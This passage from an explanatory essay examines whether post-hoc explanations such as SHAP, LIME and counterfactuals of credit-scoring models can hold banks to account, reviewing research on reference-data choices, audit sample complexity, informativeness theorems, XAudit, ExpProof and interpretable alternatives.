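
| Reference average (*a*, *b*) | Reference score | Attribution to job change | Attribution to missed repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 3 × (1 − 0) = 3 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 | 3 × (1 − 1) = 0 |

Both rows are correct, since the attributions in each add up to the gap between Mr. Smith's score and the reference score. He differs from people who all changed jobs and never missed a repayment only in his missed repayment, and from people who all missed a repayment and kept their jobs only in his job change. As with the points rule, only one of the two explanations would lead him to check his repayment record.

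The model in this example is very simple, so complexity alone does not cause the ambiguity. In this case, though, Mr. Smith could clear it up by reading the formula.

The 2022 paper makes the same point with an artificial dataset of two groups, which could stand for men and women applying for credit. It explains the decision about one member of the first group twice, with the same decision function. Changing the reference data from the first group alone to both groups moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.

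This is compatible with the best-known argument for SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's proof that only one way of dividing a prediction among its features has three desirable properties, among them that the shares add up correctly. The proof applies only after someone has decided what the model's output would be if a feature were missing. Models usually can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from reference data, and there are several ways to do that.

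Merrick and Taly show how much depends on this step. They imagine a removal firm whose hiring model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of whether they can lift. In their data, everyone who lifts well is a man. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as originally defined divides the credit equally between his sex and his lifting. A common variant, which ignores the correlation between the two features, gives all the credit to his sex. An applicant could not tell from the first explanation that the firm hires only men.

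They also experimented with real loan data from Lending Club, an American lender. Their model rejected a borrower with a high income. When he was compared with all applicants, the attributions for his credit score, income and ratio of debt to income rounded to 0.00, and the number of accounts he had recently opened explained most of the result. When he was compared only with accepted applicants, those three features had attributions of 0.02 to 0.03, and the number of recently opened accounts still had the largest, at 0.11. Changing the comparison group therefore had a much smaller effect on the explanation than in the artificial examples.

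Merrick and Taly think the person who receives the explanation should choose the comparison. A rejected borrower would presumably want to know how he differs from people who got a loan. A law could adopt this idea and take one of the four choices away from the bank, but the bank would still choose the model and the explanation method.

None of these experiments involves a real provider. The 2022 paper shows that a bank would have considerable freedom to choose among explanations, at least with tabular data and standard methods, but not that any bank has done so. The authors also did not test whether applicants who receive different explanations act differently. Other researchers have shown that a provider can manipulate explanations deliberately, but the paper's argument does not depend on this, because ordinary, defensible choices are enough to change the explanation.

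### Can a simplified explanation still be true?

Some philosophers think critics of post-hoc explanations ask for too much. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) gives the example of a driver who says the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch. His explanation is true even though it leaves out nearly all the physics and mechanics. Similarly, engineers and scientists use the ideal gas law to explain how gases behave, although it ignores the size of molecules. On this view, a simplified account of a model fails only if it omits a detail that matters to the outcome. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a related argument about science: approximate explanations of a model may help researchers understand what they are modelling, even if some parts of the explanation are not strictly true.

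This is a good answer to the claim that post-hoc explanations must be false because they simplify. Bordt and colleagues object instead that several simplified explanations can be acceptable at once. In the car example, the engine also died because the car was in gear. Which of the two explanations the driver gives doesn't matter until there is an accident and his insurer and the manufacturer disagree about who should pay.

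The Cardiff essay nearly identifies this problem. It argues that a good explanation points to the change that would best help the person concerned, and concedes that this depends on her circumstances. Doubling a down payment is impossible for most people but easy for someone with rich parents. A bank would have to ask the applicant which changes are realistic, and it has little reason to do so in an adversarial context.

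### Different answers to different questions

A more technical objection is that LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals do not really contradict each other, because each measures something different about the decision function. Sarpong and Commey take this view, and argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct. They want researchers to state the assumptions behind each attribution, and offer a ten-item checklist for doing so.

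Bordt and colleagues anticipated the objection in a footnote. They write that readers who know the methods may feel that comparing them is unfair because they measure different things, and reply that this is exactly their point. The reply works in the setting they have in mind, where the bank can choose which question to answer and Mr. Smith, who asked only why it turned him down, may not notice that there was more than one. A completed checklist would tell an expert which question the bank had picked, but the bank could still pick the convenient one.

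Bordt and von Luxburg later gave a fuller answer, without Finck, in *Statistics without Interpretation* (2024). They argue that an explanation is a statistic, like an average. An average reduces a large set of data to one number, and an explanation algorithm reduces a complicated function, together with a data point and often a reference population, to a short list of numbers. There are infinitely many ways to do this, and most of them produce nothing useful. Calling the result an explanation is therefore a claim, and whoever makes it should say which question the numbers answer. Until then, Bordt and von Luxburg suggest, people should assume that the numbers have no useful meaning.

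The revised version, *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024), which Bordt and von Luxburg wrote with Raidl, compares feature attribution with the history of computability. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several definitions of what a procedure can compute. These turned out to be equivalent, which is a strong reason to think that they had captured the idea. Feature attribution methods are all supposed to find the features that were "important", but their results differ, so they cannot all be capturing the same idea of importance.

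This accepts much of the objection. The methods do measure different things, but nobody has made clear enough which everyday question LIME and SHAP each answer. The three authors compare this with the *p*-value, a basic statistical tool that has a precise meaning but that trained scientists still misread all the time. They expect most explanations to be useful mainly to experts, which is a problem for a law meant to inform people like Mr. Smith.

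They make an exception for counterfactual explanations, which answer a clear question and can be understood by anyone. This is compatible with the 2022 paper, though it sounds more favourable. A clear question can have more than a hundred correct answers, as the German Credit experiment showed, and the later papers are about what an explanation means, not who chooses it.

Both versions also warn against using explanations to check whether a model is fair. A feature such as sex can have an attribution of zero in a model that discriminates. Statisticians already have measures of fairness, and the authors see no reason to guess at them from an explanation when someone with access to the model could calculate them.

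## What can be proved about explanations and audits

The advice to measure fairness directly comes from the 2022 paper, where Bordt and colleagues made it the last step of their argument. Even to check whether the bank's explanation has anything to do with its model, an examiner must be able to enter data into the model and see what it decides. With that access she can look for discrimination directly, so the explanation adds nothing.

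### What an examiner can check

In the more restricted of the two cases they consider, the examiner can submit a description of any applicant, real or invented, and the bank returns a decision and an explanation. She knows which features the model uses but sees neither the code nor the training data. This is enough to check whether the explanations are consistent. If the bank says that income was decisive, a different income should change the decision, and two nearly identical applicants should get similar explanations. She can also ignore the explanations, run her own dataset through the model and compare how often it approves men and women. She could resubmit Mr. Smith's application without the missed repayment. The authors acknowledge that such tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but here the examiner, not the bank, designs the test.

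In the other case, the examiner also gets the source code and the training data. She can check whether the bank implemented its explanation method properly and chose sensible settings, and she can retrain the model or compute other explanations. These checks rule out crude manipulation, but they can't show that the bank gave the wrong explanation, because she has no correct one to compare it with.

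The authors leave open exactly what queries can establish, and they do not claim that queries can establish everything that matters legally. They are also cautious about full access. If a large team built the system, rerunning and retraining it could take more staff and money than an examiner has, and the authors think doing so might even be impossible.

The argument is strongest for questions about the system as a whole, such as whether it discriminates. Mr. Smith wants to know about his own refusal, and he can't query the model. An examiner could test his application for him, but someone would have to do that for every refused applicant who asked. The GDPR also gives the applicant the right to an explanation, so a bank could not satisfy that right by passing an audit. Direct testing, too, depends on the bank's honesty. In the restricted case, the bank computes its answers in private, so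 it could use one model for the examiner and another for its customers.

### How many applicants an audit needs

Refused applicants could also try to check the bank without an examiner by pooling their letters. The 2022 paper mentions this only briefly, and the redundancy argument does not fully cover it, because applicants cannot choose which cases the model decides. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many letters the applicants would need. Von Luxburg wrote this paper and her group's other theoretical papers on explanations without Finck.

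In their framework, an explanation is a region around the applicant and a simple rule that imitates the model inside that region. For example, the bank might tell Mr. Smith that it refuses people who earn less than 35,000 euros and have missed a repayment. The rule fails for anyone in the region for whom it gives a different decision from the model. The auditor sets a limit on how often a rule may fail and tries to estimate the share of all explanations that exceed it. She sees only a random sample of applicants, with their decisions and explanations.

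To test Mr. Smith's explanation, she needs other applicants who fall into his region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of applicants an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ, the locality, is the share of the population that the smallest region contains. If she has too few, any method she uses will, for some model and set of explanations, give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. They also give a method that works with enough applicants, and the number it needs also grows with 1/λ. If Mr. Smith's region covers one percent of applicants, about one letter in a hundred helps to test his explanation. If it covers one applicant in a million, an association would have to collect about a million letters to expect one that helps.

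Regions can easily become that small when a model uses many features. In the paper's example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model accepts points on the inner and outer spheres and rejects those on the middle one. If a point on the outer sphere is explained with a linear rule inside a ball, either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−*d*) of all the data, where *d* is the number of features. That is about one point in 20,000 with ten features, and less than one in a billion with twenty, the number in the German Credit data.

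Credit data do not lie on nested spheres, and the authors do not measure λ for any real lending model. They accept that an auditor can check one kind of explanation, anchors, on tables with few features. Anchors are rules like the one about income and repayments, and the algorithm tries to make them cover as many people as possible. So the authors' claim that groups of users "are never in the position to audit explanations" goes further than their theorems. SHAP also falls outside the framework, since it does not define a region.

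Within these limits, the result supports the 2022 paper's claim that an outsider generally cannot show that an explanation is misleading. It doesn't address the claim that one decision has many acceptable explanations. An explanation that passes the audit approximates the model well, but the bank may have picked it from several that do. An examiner who can query the model is also better placed than the letter-writers, because she can invent realistic applicants inside Mr. Smith's region instead of waiting for real ones.

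### What one explanation reveals about a model

Even an honest explanation may reveal very little. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues studied how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Bordt and von Luxburg supervised the work.

Suppose an auditor knows only that the bank's model belongs to some class of functions. Mr. Smith's score rules out every function that would have given him a different one, and leaves a class *F*(predict). The explanation may rule out more functions and leave a smaller class, *F*(explain). The authors call the explanation **informative** if the smaller class is also less complex:

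*R*ₙ(*F*(explain)) < *R*ₙ(*F*(predict))

*R*ₙ is the Rademacher complexity, a standard measure in learning theory. To compute it, one draws *n* people at random, flips a coin for each to assign a label of +1 or −1, and finds the function in the class that fits these random labels best. The complexity is the average quality of this fit. If the class can fit every possible labeling of the *n* people, the auditor learns nothing about how the model treats them from knowing that it belongs to the class.

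The earlier risk score, 2*a* + 3*b*, illustrates the definition if *a* and *b* can now take any value. Mr. Smith has *a* = *b* = 1 and a score of 5. A gradient explanation reports how steeply the score rises at his position, which is by 2 for each unit of *a* and 3 for each unit of *b*. If the auditor knows that the score is linear, she can work out the whole model from his score and these slopes. But if the score may deviate from a straight line by tiny, steep wiggles, the slopes might belong to a wiggle, and she learns nothing from them about anyone else.

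Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for several methods:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the auditor also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | that the slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a limit on the tree's depth |
| Counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a limit on the tree's depth |

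The SHAP result is the least obvious because SHAP averages the model's output over much of the population. But apart from the model's overall average, Mr. Smith's SHAP values depend only on the output for people who share at least one exact value with him. A deep enough tree can put every other applicant in the auditor's sample into a tiny compartment that contains no such people. The model could therefore treat the other applicants in any way and still produce the same chart for Mr. Smith. The proof assumes continuous features, on which two people almost never have exactly the same value. It does not carry over directly to credit data, which also contain categories that many applicants share, such as housing status.

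An algorithm finds the counterfactual in the table by searching for some nearby point with a different outcome. If the bank could guarantee that this was the nearest such point, the explanation would be informative even for very large classes, because everyone closer to Mr. Smith than that point must get the same decision as he did. Practical algorithms give no such guarantee. The paper also shows that a gradient explanation can become informative if the bank certifies that the gradient changes only slowly in the surrounding area.

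They conclude that current explanations of complex models provide no "tangible information" about the decision function. This follows from the theorems for an auditor who wants to learn how the model treats other people, but it is too strong for Mr. Smith. If the bank truthfully tells him that he would have received the loan with 10,000 euros more, he knows one additional value of the function, and it may be the only one he needs. They anticipate the objection that a local explanation should be about one decision and not the whole model. They reply that explanation algorithms all examine the model at other points too, and that nobody can judge an algorithm's quality from isolated explanations. This is a good reason to test algorithms the way they propose, but it doesn't make the statement about 10,000 euros useless to Mr. Smith.

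The definition also does not measure how much an explanation reveals. If the bank disclosed a limit on the depth of its trees, a SHAP chart would count as informative, even though it might narrow the possibilities only slightly.

These theorems raise a difficulty for the 2022 paper, which recommended post-hoc explanations for finding errors in models and for other cooperative uses. Günther and colleagues point out that their results apply to those uses too, so a well-meaning developer gets no more information from a SHAP chart than an opponent would. If the theory describes real models well, how informative an explanation is depends at least as much on whether the model is simple or complex as on whether the context is cooperative or adversarial. Günther and colleagues also find it "hard to imagine" that current methods would be appropriate under the AI Act. But the duty in Article 86 is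 modest enough that a bank might meet it with an explanation that is not informative in the theorems' sense.

### Where SHAP gets it right

An earlier result from the group is more favourable. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, looked at models that compute a separate effect for each feature and add the effects up:

*f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*_d(*x*_d)

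In a generalized additive model, each feature's effect can follow any curve, but no feature may change the effect of another. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the usual version of SHAP recovers each of these effects, up to a constant that depends on the reference data. Their result allows curves and correlated features, whereas Lundberg and Lee's formula covered only linear models with independent features.

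The bank's points table is a model of this kind. Mr. Smith gets three points for his income and loses two for the missed repayment. If the reference population averages 4 points for income and −0.5 for repayments, SHAP subtracts these averages from his points, which gives 3 − 4 = −1 for income and −2 − (−0.5) = −1.5 for the repayment.

When a model's features do interact, SHAP divides each joint effect equally among the features involved. A feature that takes part in several interactions can therefore have an attribution of zero if their effects cancel out. Different models can also have identical SHAP values, so nobody can tell from the values alone whether a model is simple or full of interactions. The authors do not claim that SHAP suits every function, and their guarantee holds for a type of model that the bank could explain by publishing one curve per feature. It therefore helps least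 with the models that most need explaining. Günther and colleagues later proved that, even for additive models, a single SHAP explanation is not informative if the curves can have any shape, because it gives only one point on each curve.

### Explanations that save queries

The redundancy argument concerns what an examiner can find out, not how much work it takes. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) show in *XAudit* that explanations can greatly reduce that work. Their auditor wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as postal code, meaning that changing only that feature would change the decision for someone. Without explanations, she can query random pairs of applicants who differ only in postal code. If the decision changes for one pair in a thousand, she needs on the order of a thousand pairs.

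For a linear model, one counterfactual explanation is enough to show which features the model uses, as long as it is the nearest point with a different outcome. The shortest path to a straight decision boundary meets it at a right angle and changes every feature that has any weight in the model, so if the postal code stays the same, the model does not use it.

For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision. On a tree of depth nine trained on the Adult-Income data, the auditor needed 11 queries on average to discover that the model used a person's sex, compared with 248 for random testing. On a tree of depth fifteen for credit defaults, she needed 54 instead of 905. Anchors also reduced the number of queries in typical cases, but not in the worst case.

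The auditor and the bank agree on the explanation method beforehand, so the bank can choose only the model. The main difficulty is that the results assume truthful answers, which an auditor can't count on in an adversarial context. Yadav and colleagues also discuss what happens when the bank lies. If it answers every query from a model other than the one it uses, no auditor can detect this. If it reports decisions correctly but invents anchors, the auditor can check the anchors against sampled data, but detecting an error of size Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, while direct testing takes about 1/Δ. For Δ = 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 samples against 100. They therefore advise auditors who expect lies not to use anchors, which agrees with the 2022 paper.

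### Cryptographic proof of an explanation

Another reply, *ExpProof* by Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), accepts the 2022 paper's account of the problem and tries to make the bank's honesty verifiable with cryptography. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string that binds it to one set of model parameters without revealing them. With each decision it then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets Mr. Smith verify that the bank computed his explanation with LIME from the committed model, but reveals nothing else about the model. Because LIME uses random samples, the bank and Mr. Smith each contribute a random number, so the bank can't keep drawing new samples until it likes the result.

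With standard LIME, the bank's computation took at most about a minute and a half, and checking a proof took about 0.12 seconds. The models were small, however, with two layers of 16 units in the neural networks and five or six trees in the random forests.

*ExpProof* undercuts one premise of the redundancy argument. Bordt and colleagues assumed that nobody could check an explanation against the model without querying it, but this system would let Mr. Smith do so from home. It would also prevent the bank from switching methods or settings between applicants. The bank would still choose the model, however, and unless a regulator did so, it would also choose the methods and settings in advance. In *ExpProof*, Yadav and colleagues concede that a bank could train a model to make biased decisions and give innocuous explanations of them. A further proof covering the training could prevent this,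 but the bank could still compare two ordinary models that predict equally well and commit to the one with the more convenient explanations.

Commitments might be more useful for direct testing than for explanations, because they would stop the bank from showing the examiner a different model from the one it uses on customers. Other researchers have used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a confidential model is fair, and an examiner who receives such a proof doesn't need an explanation as well.

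### The alternatives to post-hoc explanation

Bordt and colleagues suggest external examination as a better way to hold the users of black boxes to account, though they describe testing such systems when the parties have opposing interests as "heavily underexplored". They are less confident about documentation, which the draft AI Act already required. A bank, for example, makes many choices about data, features and algorithms while developing a model, and an examiner may be unable to challenge these choices even if the bank has recorded them all. The documentation might then only make the system look objective.

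As long as the bank uses a black box, neither explanations nor regulation can completely remove its discretion. If lawmakers are unwilling to allow any, the only solution the authors see is to forbid the black box and require an inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained model. Bordt and von Luxburg's work on additive models gives some idea of how much accuracy the bank would lose. On four datasets, including German Credit, additive models without interactions predicted fairly well compared with boosted trees, random forests and a nearest-neighbour method. On the more complex datasets, a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. Four small datasets are not enough to establish what would happen at a large lender, but the results give no sign that a bank would lose much accuracy.

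In 2022 the authors knew of no research on interpretable models in adversarial contexts. *XAudit*, which appeared in the same month as the final version of their paper, comes close because it studies linear models and small decision trees, which are simple enough to read. But its auditor cannot read them because the bank keeps the model confidential, and its main results assume an honest bank. A bank that had to publish its model could still protect itself, for example by looking for a points table that predicts well but replaces a feature it would have to justify with a harmless-looking, closely correlated one. Mr. Smith could not easily detect this substitution from the table.
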